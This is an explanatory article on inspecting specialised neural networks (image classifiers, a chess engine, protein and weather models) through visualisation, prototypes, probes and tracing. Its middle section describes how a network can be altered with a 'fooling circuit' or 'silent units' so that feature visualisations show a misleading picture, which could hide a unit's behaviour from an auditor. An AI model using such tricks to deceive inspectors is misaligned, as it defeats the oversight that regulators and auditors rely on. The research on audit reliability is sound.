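# How to inspect specialised AI systems that do not converse: visualisation, prototypes, attention highlighting, sonar-style probing and tracing

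## What there is to inspect in a system that cannot explain itself

A specialised AI system is a neural network that does one narrow job and returns something other than language, such as a label, a score, a chess move or a map of air pressure. These networks sort photographs, flag synthetic speech, model proteins, forecast weather and steer robots. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes down the method the network ends up using, because training sets the millions of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. The field of interpretability tries to recover that method from the finished network. Much of its recent literature concerns chatbots, but many of its techniques work just as well on networks that don't produce language.

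Four examples show the range of these systems. An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list ("dog", "fire engine"). Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built around a neural network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studies the part that proposes moves, which has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and which takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move. ESM-2 reads a protein as a string of amino acids. In training, about 15% of the amino acids are hidden at random and the network predicts them from the rest (*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026). GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere and returns the state six hours later, and it can forecast days ahead by using each forecast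 as the next input. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026), training fits weather models like this one to a dataset without regard to prior physical knowledge. Good forecasts therefore do not show whether the model computes anything resembling physics.

None of these networks has an output that could contain a reason. A developer could add a second network and train it to write explanations, using examples written by people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) find that this arrangement favours convincing text, with no guarantee that the text matches the decision. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the network computes, even if it makes no sense to people, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random meaningful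 words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the highlighted words more than the punctuation and so make better decisions, but they learn nothing true about how the system works.

Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they use proxies, such as deleting the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls validation an open problem because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input, so researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

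### One position on its way through a chess network

Leela treats each of the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats a word. It first gives each square its own list of numbers, and each of its 15 layers then rewrites the 64 lists, mixing in information from other squares. These numbers are the *activations*, and anyone who runs the network on their own machine can save them after any layer. The component that produces an activation is a *unit*. A unit is one neuron or, in the convolutional networks common in image work, one channel, which is a single pattern detector applied across the whole picture. Usage varies, and *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) counts each element of a channel's output map as a neuron, which gives far larger totals.

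The mixing between squares can also be inspected. Leela is a transformer, a design in which components called attention heads compute how heavily each square draws on every other square. For each board, every head produces a 64 by 64 table of these *attention weights*, which a purely convolutional image classifier does not have.

The network finally produces *logits*, one raw score per possible move. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum over all moves. This conversion hides some changes. If a move has a probability of 99.9%, lowering its logit by 2 still leaves it above 99%, so studies of small effects often use logits or log odds.

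All of this comes from a single forward run. Computing *gradients* takes a second run, backwards from one chosen output. A gradient is how fast that output changes when an input or an activation changes very slightly, and one backward run computes it for every input and activation at once. It describes only the effect of small changes to the case being inspected. Removing a piece from the board is a large change, so the gradient may predict its effect poorly.

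Recording a model's internal activations is easier than interpreting them. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) recorded GraphCast's activations after layer 8 for the weather of 2007 to 2018. Each six-hour step produced 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on the network's internal mesh, or about 21 million numbers in total. Most studies of AI weather models do not examine internal activations, according to *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026). One of the first to do so was *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025).

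### Why a single activation is hard to read

An *embedding* is the list of activations by which a network represents a whole input or a part of it, such as a photograph, a square or an amino acid. The smallest version of ESM-2 gives each amino acid 320 numbers. ESMC, a newer protein model with six billion weights, gives it 2,560 at the layer that *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) examines. Inputs with similar properties have embeddings close together, so embeddings are useful for comparing cases. However, the individual numbers are hard to interpret. *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains that nobody could point to the number that reflects an amino acid's polarity, and that one number may represent a combination of properties.

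The leading explanation is *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are units, so that one unit takes part in several features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. The colours can be represented by arrows 120 degrees apart: red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The test for red multiplies each unit's activation by red's matching coordinate and adds the results. The sum is 1 when only red is present and −0.5 when only green is present, so a rule that sets negative values to zero gives the right answer in both cases. When green and blue are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three colours are present, they all read 0. The scheme therefore works best when features seldom occur together, but it makes the first unit respond to every colour. *Toy Models of Superposition*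 (2022), from a team at Anthropic, showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training, for example with five rarely active features in two dimensions.

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compared the units of a working protein model, the smallest ESM-2, with the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. In any one layer, at most 46 units clearly matched a concept from a protein database, against up to 2,548 learned features. The number of concepts covered rose from 15 to 143. Part of the gap arises because a layer has only 320 units while the autoencoder has roughly 10,000 features, so the shares that match are about 14% and 25%. But having more features is not enough to produce matches. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights and trained the autoencoder again, it yielded no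 features for these biological concepts, only features for individual amino acid types.

Controllers that read continuous sensors are even harder to inspect, because they have no words, squares or amino acids to which an inspector could attach a feature. *Mechanistic interpretability for non-NLP people, a primer*, a researcher's blog post, raises this difficulty for robotics.

### Two ways to overclaim

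Asking why a classifier labelled a particular photograph "dog" is different from asking how it recognises dogs in general. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces separate lines of research to these two questions, and findings about one do not always apply to the other. For example, Cruz found that one attention head in the chess network Leela mattered more than any other in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. The same head mattered less in other types of puzzle, and in two types no head mattered much, so the claim that "this head handles look-ahead" would be true of only some positions.

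Gu and Last amplified a GraphCast feature associated with convection, the rising of warm moist air, and reduced the error in the central pressure of seven tropical cyclones by a median of 51%. That figure uses the amplification strength that, in hindsight, worked best for each storm. When they chose the strength for each storm using the other six, the median error was 7.43 hectopascals, worse than the 6.40 of the original forecast. The feature therefore influences particular forecasts, but nobody yet has a general correction for the model.

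An inspector can just as easily mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose a unit in an image classifier is active whenever a picture contains a dog. To learn whether the classifier relies on that unit, the inspector has to intervene. Räuker and colleagues explain that if the unit is the network's only dog detector, removing it should make the network worse at classifying dogs. If the network classifies dogs as well as before, either its output does not depend on that unit or other units compensate for the loss. Cruz reports that a small classifier trained on the activations of Leela, a chess network, could identify the opponent's coming moves, but replacing the activations on the relevant squares gave no conclusive evidence that Leela uses them to choose its own move. Sharkey and colleagues suggest using such classifiers to generate hypotheses, then confirming them with interventions.

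A feature can also affect a model's output without corresponding to anything a person would recognise. One GraphCast feature is active at the same mesh points whatever the weather, so it does not represent a physical quantity. When Gu and Last removed it, the 48-hour error in geopotential height, a standard measure of the large-scale pressure pattern, rose by 1.50 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature with similar coverage had almost no effect. Many other features tied to fixed mesh points had smaller effects, so the experiment shows that such dependence exists but not how common it is. An inspector who kept only features with a sensible physical label would have missed this one.

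### A detector small enough to check by hand

Nobody knows in advance how a real network works, so when a technique gives an unexpected result, it is hard to tell whether the technique is faulty or the network is surprising. Sharkey and colleagues list one remedy, which is to test techniques on toy networks with hand-set weights, because the builder knows exactly how they work. The detector below is a toy network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each input represents a warning sign and is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is absent.

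h1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = 1 − h1

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Its output is constant for negative inputs, so the gradient there is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives this as the canonical example of how an important input can receive no credit from a gradient. The curve has a corner at exactly zero, where software usually sets the gradient to zero by convention.

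A *natural input* is one of the kind that the system meets in training or use. The detector has four:

| x1 | x2 | 1 − x1 − x2 | h1 | x1 − x2 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output is 1 when at least one sign is present. It is computed from h1, which is active only when both signs are absent. The unit h2 is active on only one natural input, (1, 0), and has no effect on the output. Two of the four natural inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), put h1 exactly at its corner. The formulas also accept values such as x1 = 0.5 or x1 = −3, but these never occur in the detector's ordinary use.

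*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network that behaves like the h1 and y part of the detector to show how both deletions and gradients can miss an input that matters. That network has no equivalent of h2, which is included in the detector as an example of a unit that looks meaningful but contributes nothing.

### From question to technique

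Most inspections start from one of six questions, and the answer depends on how much of the system the inspector can access. In the table, "sonar-style probing" means sending a known disturbance into a model and measuring the response. The term is not an established one, and the method is unrelated to *probes*, which are small classifiers trained on activations.

| Question | Technique | Access it needs |
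|---|---|---|
| What excites this unit? | Visualisation: find or build the inputs that activate it most | Activations to find them in a dataset; gradients as well to build them by the usual methods |
| What does the model count as typical? | Prototypes: compare the case with examples that stand for a class or concept | Activations and a set of reference examples; retraining if the prototypes are to form part of the network |
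| What do its activations reveal? | Probes: train a small classifier on them | Activations and labelled inputs; the model itself stays unchanged |
| Where did it look? | Attention highlighting: colour the input by supposed importance | Attention weights, other activations or gradients, depending on the map |
| What happens if I disturb the input? | Sonar-style probing: change the input in a known way and measure the response | Outputs only; activations too, if the response inside the network is of interest |
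| Which internal part carried the decision? | Tracing: replace or remove activations and see whether the output changes | Activations, with permission to overwrite them; gradients for faster approximations |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) name these levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access covers only queries and outputs. White-box access adds weights, activations, gradients and the freedom to retrain, and grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data and documentation. It matters particularly for prototypes, because an inspector without the training set must get examples elsewhere.

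Owners often refuse white-box access because they fear someone will copy the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that addresses this concern, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the system through an interface or in a secure room but never gets the weights themselves. This would allow everything in the table's last column, provided the auditor also has the data. They also ask auditors to disclose what access they had. That is a good first thing to check when judging a finished inspection, because outputs alone are not enough evidence to identify the internal part behind a decision.

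## Visualisation: building or finding the input that excites a unit

To learn what a unit responds to, an inspector can look at the inputs that activate it most. She can find them by running a large set of natural inputs through the network and keeping those with the highest activations, or she can build one by following the gradient to increase the unit's activation. Building an input this way is called activation maximisation or feature visualisation. Erhan and colleagues proposed it in 2009, and a 2017 version by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert became the standard for image classifiers. Much of what researchers believe about the inside of these networks is based on the resulting pictures, but tests since 2020 have given reasons to trust the pictures less.

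### Climbing the gradient

Training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply the procedure to four image classifiers:

1. Choose a target *f*, such as the activation of one channel or the logit of one class.
2. Start from random noise, *x*.
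3. Run the network forwards to get *f*, then backwards to get its gradient with respect to every pixel.
4. Move each pixel a small way in the direction that raises *f*: x ← x + η·∂f/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
5. Constrain the result, for example by keeping pixel values in range, and repeat. Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000 steps.

Several of these choices affect the resulting image. For a class, the target should be the logit rather than the probability, because the probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. For a channel, the usual target is its average activation over the whole image. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that there is no principled rule for when to stop. They stopped some of their optimisation runs where the image looked best, between step 6 and step 512.

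The two-input detector from the previous section shows what can go wrong. The target is its output y, and the climb starts from (0.2, 0.1) instead of noise. These inputs sum to 0.3, so h1 is 0.7 and y is 0.3. A small increase in either input raises y by the same amount, so the gradient is (1, 1). With η = 0.05, each step adds 0.05 to both inputs and 0.1 to y. After seven steps the input is (0.55, 0.45), h1 is 0, y is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the climb stops.

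No input scores higher than this one, but it resembles none of the detector's four natural inputs. Either sign alone is enough for the detector, but someone who saw only this result might conclude that it needs a bit of both. The result also depends on where the climb began. Starting from (0.1, 0.2) leads to (0.45, 0.55), because every step changes both inputs equally and keeps the difference between them at 0.1.

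Visualisation fails differently for h2. At (0.2, 0.1) the unit's gradient is (1, −1), so x1 rises and x2 falls without end unless the inspector restricts both to the range from 0 to 1. With that restriction, the climb ends at (1, 0), which is a natural input and the one that activates h2. But the inspector cannot tell from the picture that h2 has no effect on the detector's output. At (0.1, 0.2), h2 and its gradient are both zero, so the climb never starts.

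### What the constraints add to the picture

On a real image classifier, climbing the gradient without constraints usually produces an image that activates the unit very strongly but looks like noise to people. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the gradient's large high-frequency components, meaning variation from one pixel to the next. The same sensitivity makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that cause a wrong answer. When classifying ordinary photographs, networks may also use fine detail that people cannot recognise. The noise could therefore partly reflect what excites the unit, and a constraint that removes it makes the image easier to read but may make it less faithful.

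Random transformations are the simplest constraint. Before each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little, so only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. This assumes the unit's real feature survives them too, which may be false for a unit that responds to an exact position or angle. Deeper networks need more and larger transformations. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method of Olah and colleagues needed a dozen transformations on VGG, an older network, and that no number is enough on modern ones.

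Frequency penalties reduce noise directly, by blurring the image at each step or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, but they also suppress real edges. Olah and colleagues used a gentler version, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine (its Fourier spectrum) and boosts the coarse waves during optimisation. Fine detail can still appear, but only if the gradient consistently favours it. This method assumes that fine detail is mostly noise. The boost no longer works on a recent vision transformer. Fel and colleagues averaged the spectra of the images generated for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard photograph collection, and found far more energy in the high frequencies than real photographs have.

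MACO, the method Fel and colleagues propose, replaces the penalty with a fixed rule. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural photographs and lets the climb change only the phases. This halves the number of values to adjust and leaves only two transformations, random cropping and added noise. The justification is that people in vision experiments recognise objects mainly by phase, but a network may well respond to magnitudes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to be informative, particularly if the network has learned a spurious feature.

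Fel and colleagues also measured how much making the pictures look natural lowers the logit. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, MACO's pictures reached an average logit of 5.12. When they removed the cropping, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the logit rose to 11.7 and the pictures looked less like photographs of the class. The pictures a reader would be shown therefore had a much lower logit than the strongest ones available.

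Generative models impose the strongest constraints on the image. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises a list of numbers placed in front of the input to BERT, a language model, instead of optimising pixels directly. BERT fills the blanks in a sentence. The image generator Stable Diffusion then draws what the sentence describes, and the classifier scores the drawing. The gradient runs back through all three networks, and only the list of numbers changes. The results are realistic, but the method can reveal only what BERT's vocabulary can name and Stable Diffusion can draw. Fel and colleagues object to generative models in general because, they argue, nobody can separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's.

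Carnemolla and colleagues tested part of this objection by starting the prompt with a misleading word, such as "lion" when the target was "tiger". DEXTER still arrived at features of the right class. So the starting words do not determine the result, but Stable Diffusion may still bias the images. If it tends to generate tigers in long grass, the grass will appear whether or not the classifier responds to it.

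DEXTER is nevertheless good at flagging features that may be spurious. For the class "dog sled" in one ResNet-50, its images of the five most active features in the last hidden layer contained no sled, and human annotators had already marked all five features as spurious. In a comparison over 30 classes, Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images per class from DEXTER's prompts and another 100 from the class name alone. For classes with spurious features, about 63 of DEXTER's images activated the target, compared with 43 of those generated from the class name. For classes with genuine features, the figures were nearly equal, at 88 and 86. DEXTER's advantage is thus mostly in classes whose names are a poor guide to what the classifier uses, though the results varied widely between classes. Optimising a prompt takes about ten minutes per class.

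### Showing natural inputs instead

Retrieving natural examples takes less computation than building an input and needs no gradients. The inspector runs a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation for each input and displays the top few, often nine. She can also crop each image to the region that activates the unit and include the inputs that activate it least. For the detector, the table in the previous section is already a complete display. It shows that either sign is enough, which the built input (0.55, 0.45) obscured.

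The drawback of natural inputs is that they contain many things at once. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so a page of dog photographs may not show whether the unit responds to the eyes or the face. Supporters of activation maximisation argued that a picture built to excite the unit isolates the cause of its response. A group at the University of Tübingen tested this claim on people.

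In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for a channel of Inception-V1, an image classifier. These were either built pictures in Olah's style or natural photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. They were right 82% of the time with built pictures and 92% with photographs, against 50% for guessing, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With only one reference image, the scores fell to 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that Olah and colleagues had picked out as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones. The task was easy by design, because one of the two new photographs activated the channel very strongly and the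 other hardly at all. The results therefore do not show how well people would predict activations in between.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports a harder test. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different area, and chose the copy that activated the unit more. This tests the claim about causes, since someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should expect covering the eye to reduce its activation. Participants scored 60% with no reference images, 67% with built pictures, and between 66% and 67% with photographs or a mix of both. The built pictures therefore helped a little, but no more than the alternatives.

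Both experiments used one old network and one method, and should now be treated as historical results. The problem persists in newer networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a large study of the same kind that found no practically relevant differences in how well people could interpret single units across model and training-set sizes. Fel and colleagues repeated the patch test with 174 participants on the output units of three networks. Olah-style pictures did not significantly improve results over no pictures, but MACO's pictures did. Their study had no group that saw natural photographs, however, so it does not show that MACO beats this simpler option.

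Natural examples have their own bias. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that strong activations are rare, so if an inspector displays every example above a threshold, many will be only just above it. A small change in the threshold can then replace many of the examples and suggest a different meaning. Borowski and colleagues mention that both natural and built examples can miss features. If a feature never brings a unit above 70% of its maximum, a display of maxima will omit it. An inspector can guard against this by also showing examples from the middle of the range.

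### Pictures with no connection to ordinary behaviour

While the human studies tested whether people can use the pictures, Geirhos and colleagues investigated whether the pictures have to match the network's behaviour. They began by building networks whose pictures do not match their behaviour.

Their *fooling circuit* has six units. Suppose F responds to feathers and D to doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of a climb. Three more units combine them:

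B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k must be at least as large as any activation of D or F. With k = 10, a photograph of a feather might give F = 6, D = 1 and E = 1. Then B is 0 and C is 6, so A equals F. During a climb, E is 0. If D is 4 and F is 2, then B is 4 and C is 0, so A equals D and the gradient makes the image look more like a doughnut. A therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

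Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 and could make each unit's visualisation show another unit's picture, or the *Mona Lisa*. The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its first answer is right, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. This loss came from errors in E, which distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy.

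Their other manipulation needs no classifier and relies on built images activating units far more strongly than photographs do. They paired each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50 with a *silent unit*, whose threshold is so high that no natural image reaches it. When an image is optimised to excite the original unit, the activation passes this threshold and the silent unit then determines the picture. All 512 of the layer's pictures became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

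Both tricks require someone to alter the network, which Geirhos and colleagues say will rarely be a plausible threat. The tricks still matter for audits, because a company could use them to hide a unit's behaviour from a regulator who relied on these pictures. Auditors can probably detect a particular trick once they know about it, but many variants are possible.

#### Checking unaltered networks

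The more important test concerns networks that nobody has tampered with. If a built picture of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units on its way through as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in an ordinary Inception-V1 as follows:

1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and build ten pictures for each by climbing the class's logit. Discard photographs that the network misclassifies.
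2. At each layer, compute the rank correlation between the activations for a built picture and for a photograph of the same class.
3. Compute the same correlation for pairs of photographs from one class and for pairs from different classes.
4. Rescale the results so that 1 means "as similar as two photographs of the same class" and 0 means "as similar as two photographs of different classes".

Through the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was roughly 0, meaning that a built image of a cat and a photo of a cat had no more in common than a photo of a cat and a photo of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures gave the same result.

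Differences in the earliest layers would not be alarming, since those layers respond to colours and edges. But the scores are also low in the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. High scores near the end are less reassuring than they look, because the input is optimised to excite a last-layer unit and will produce similar activations close to that unit regardless of how earlier layers process it.

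Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the built pictures score badly just because they are unusual images. They compared photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Pairs of photographs from the same class in those collections were still much more similar than built pictures were to photographs, except in the last few layers. The result comes from only ten classes, one network and one method of building pictures. Passing the check would also not prove that a method is sound. If a unit responds to grass and its picture shows a realistic cow on grass, the picture will pass but still mislead.

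#### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. Suppose an inspector knows the inputs that activate a unit most and least, along with both activations, and wants to predict the activation for a new input. If she always guesses halfway between the two known values, she will never be wrong by more than half the range. No rule for predicting from the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule and any unit, there is another unit with exactly the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. She cannot even be sure whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

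This holds for functions in general and for neural networks, including trained ones, even if she knows that the activation only ever rises (or only ever falls) as the inputs rise. It fails only under very strong assumptions. If the activation is constant, or is a straight-line function of a single number, the visualisation determines it completely. If she knows a low enough limit on how fast the activation can change, she can at least tell which extreme is closer.

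The detector illustrates the theorem. Its visualisation shows only a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (0.55, 0.45). A different unit that is active only very close to (0.55, 0.45), and inactive on all four natural inputs, could have the same visualisation. Natural examples have the same limitation, because two units can share their top ten photographs and differ on the rest.

The theorem covers the worst case over every possible input, including inputs that never occur, so it does not mean that most pictures mislead. It is compatible with the 82% in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, because people can read many units correctly and still have no way to know beforehand which ones. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a way to predict this in 84 units of Inception-V1. Units whose gradient changed direction least in the first steps of the climb were easier for people to interpret,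 with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.36. They found no relationship when they measured how far the whole climb strayed from a straight line, so they treat the correlation as preliminary.

They still consider feature visualisations useful for analysing a network's internal representations, but recommend them for exploring, not confirming. They also advise combining the pictures with other evidence, including natural examples, and running the path-similarity check on every new method. A picture can suggest to an inspector that a unit detects fur, for example, but the inspector needs to test that claim on natural inputs.

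### Repairs since 2025

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, adjust a synthetic image until its activations are distributed like those of real reference images, rather than maximising them. The reference images are either photographs of a class or the natural patches that activate a unit most, and the method compares the distributions for each channel in a few layers. It therefore avoids a picture that repeats one dog's ear forty times, which would produce too many high activations.

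VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than MACO's. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, correctly classified 67% of VITAL's pictures of ResNet-50 classes, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. ResNet-50 itself put only 29% of MACO's pictures into the class they were meant to depict. In a user study, the 58 participants also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately.

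But VITAL copies statistics from real images, so its pictures are almost bound to look realistic. It also has the same weakness as natural examples. If a unit responds to beaks and the reference photographs show birds on grass, the copied statistics include grass. Görgün and colleagues counter this by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so the picture depends on how accurate that estimate is. Their main tests cover human ratings, recognition by networks and similarity near the output, but not the layer-by-layer check that Geirhos and colleagues asked for.

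Zhou and colleagues propose sampling images instead of finding the single best one. They draw each image x with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(β·s(x)), where p(x) is how often x occurs naturally and s(x) is the activation it produces. At β = 0 this gives ordinary images, and raising β shifts the sample smoothly towards strong activations, with no threshold. For the detector's unit h2, if all four natural inputs are equally common, β = 2 gives (1, 0) a probability of 71% and each of the others about 10%. Built inputs such as (0.55, 0.45) never appear, because p is zero there.

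In a two-dimensional test with matched average activations, samples drawn this way stayed closer to the natural distribution than samples cut off at a threshold. At the highest of three activation levels, their distances from it were 0.51 and 0.62 respectively, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Nobody knows p(x) for real images, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it with a diffusion model. They apply the method to features that a relative of the sparse autoencoder learned from DINOv3, a large vision model. Unlike DEXTER, the method does not depend on words, but it still depends on an image generator.

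### Sound, proteins and chess positions

Activation maximisation suits image networks best. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an image can be adjusted in small steps, and people can judge the result at a glance. A weather model's inputs are also continuous, but few people could tell by looking whether a synthetic atmosphere was physically possible.

For audio, an inspector can listen to a layer instead, which is called sonification. When a network reads the raw waveform, each channel of an early convolutional layer outputs a series of numbers over time, which software can play as sound. The inspector hears roughly the recording after that channel has filtered it. One channel may pass only a low hum, and another only clicks.

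Several steps affect what the inspector hears when she plays a unit's activations as sound. Speech recordings commonly have 16,000 samples per second. A layer that outputs one number for every five samples produces 3,200 per second, which cannot represent frequencies above 1,600 hertz, so most of the sound of an "s" is lost. A ReLU distorts the signal by cutting off its negative values. Raising the volume to an audible level hides how weak the activation was. Deep layers may produce only 50 numbers per second, too few to play as speech, but she can use them to control the volume of the original recording and hear when the unit is active.

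Many audio networks read a spectrogram instead, which is a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Turning a channel's output back into sound requires phases, which usually come from the original recording, so clear speech in the result may come more from those phases than from the channel. As with pictures, a pattern we can hear in a layer does not necessarily affect the network's output.

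Protein sequences and board positions are harder because they can't be changed in small steps. Each position in a protein holds one of 20 amino acids, and nothing lies between alanine and glycine. An inspector can compute the gradient for the embedding, but following it leads to lists of numbers that match no amino acid, just as the detector's climb led to half-present signs. She can instead let each position hold a mixture of all 20 and round to the nearest real one at the end, but the activation may then drop sharply.

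DEXTER has the same difficulty, because words are also discrete. It uses a mathematical technique that selects one whole word at each position while still passing an approximate gradient back. But Carnemolla and colleagues found this gradient too weak to rely on, so they added a training task that rewards words that had worked before. Without this task, their score for prompts of several words fell from 75 to 12.

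A program can search small changes to an input without gradients. A protein of 100 amino acids has only 1,900 single substitutions, so a program can try them all. Trying all 20^100 possible sequences is impossible, and most of them would not fold into a working protein. In chess, a program that freely moves and adds pieces soon produces positions that break the rules, such as a board with three kings. It is therefore sensible to start with natural examples from a protein database or a collection of games.

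### Maps of embeddings

Other methods, such as t-SNE and UMAP, show many inputs at once. They reduce each input's embedding to two numbers, which give its position as a dot on a map. Both are designed to keep inputs with similar embeddings close together. t-SNE converts the distances from each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, then arranges the dots so that the map gives similar probabilities. UMAP builds a network of nearest neighbours and lays it out in two dimensions.

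In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, only local closeness is reasonably safe to interpret: dots close together usually represent inputs with similar embeddings, although squeezing many dimensions into two also creates some false neighbours. The distance between clusters generally means little. A cluster's size and density also mean little, because t-SNE spreads out dense groups and contracts sparse ones. UMAP often preserves the broad arrangement somewhat better, but the gaps between its clusters don't reliably measure distance either. Both methods have settings, such as the number of neighbours to consider, that can split one cluster or merge several, and t-SNE can show clusters in random data.

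Görgün and colleagues use a t-SNE map to compare generated pictures of five dog breeds with real photographs. The photographs form five clusters. VITAL's pictures appear in the middle of the right clusters, while Olah-style pictures appear together at a single point away from all of them. The map supports the claim that the Olah-style pictures are not close neighbours of any photograph, but it cannot show how far away they are, or that a dot in the middle of a cluster is more typical than one at its edge. Pictures from another method, DeepInversion, also appear in the right clusters, even though people can hardly recognise a dog in them. Inspectors should compute distances from the full embeddings and use the map only to decide which inputs to compare.

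## Prototypes: comparing a case with what the model treats as typical

The pictures in the previous section mostly show what excites a single unit. A *prototype* is an example that stands for a whole class or concept, and inspectors compare new cases with it. Researchers can generate a prototype from a finished classifier, build a classifier that has to compare every input with stored examples, or search natural inputs for the ones that best express a concept the model has already learned. Evidence about one of these methods rarely applies to another, so anyone judging an inspection that relies on prototypes should first find out which method produced them.

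### Generating a prototype from a finished classifier

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, look for an image that gives one class the highest possible logit while keeping the network's internal activations close to those for natural inputs. They use activation maximisation with two of the constraints described earlier: random transformations and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. To avoid favouring any class at the start, they first adjust the random starting pixels until every class is about equally likely. The maximisation then takes 512 steps.

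They tested the results with path similarity, a measure from Geirhos and colleagues. It checks whether a generated picture activates the same units as photographs do as it passes through the network. For 11 random ImageNet classes, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs per class and correlated each prototype's activations with that average. In ResNet-18, the mean rank correlation was 0.54 for prototypes, 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. In InceptionV1, the correlations were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. They required a prototype to be at least as close to the class average as real photographs are. Prototypes met this criterion in 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 layers of InceptionV1.

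Comparing a prototype with an average of photographs favours the prototype. Averaging 100 photographs removes most of what is peculiar to each one, such as its background and lighting. A generated image that lacks these details can therefore correlate better with the average than real photographs do, yet not resemble any of them. Geirhos and colleagues compared generated images with individual photographs, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, although Tagade and Rumbelow plot them side by side.

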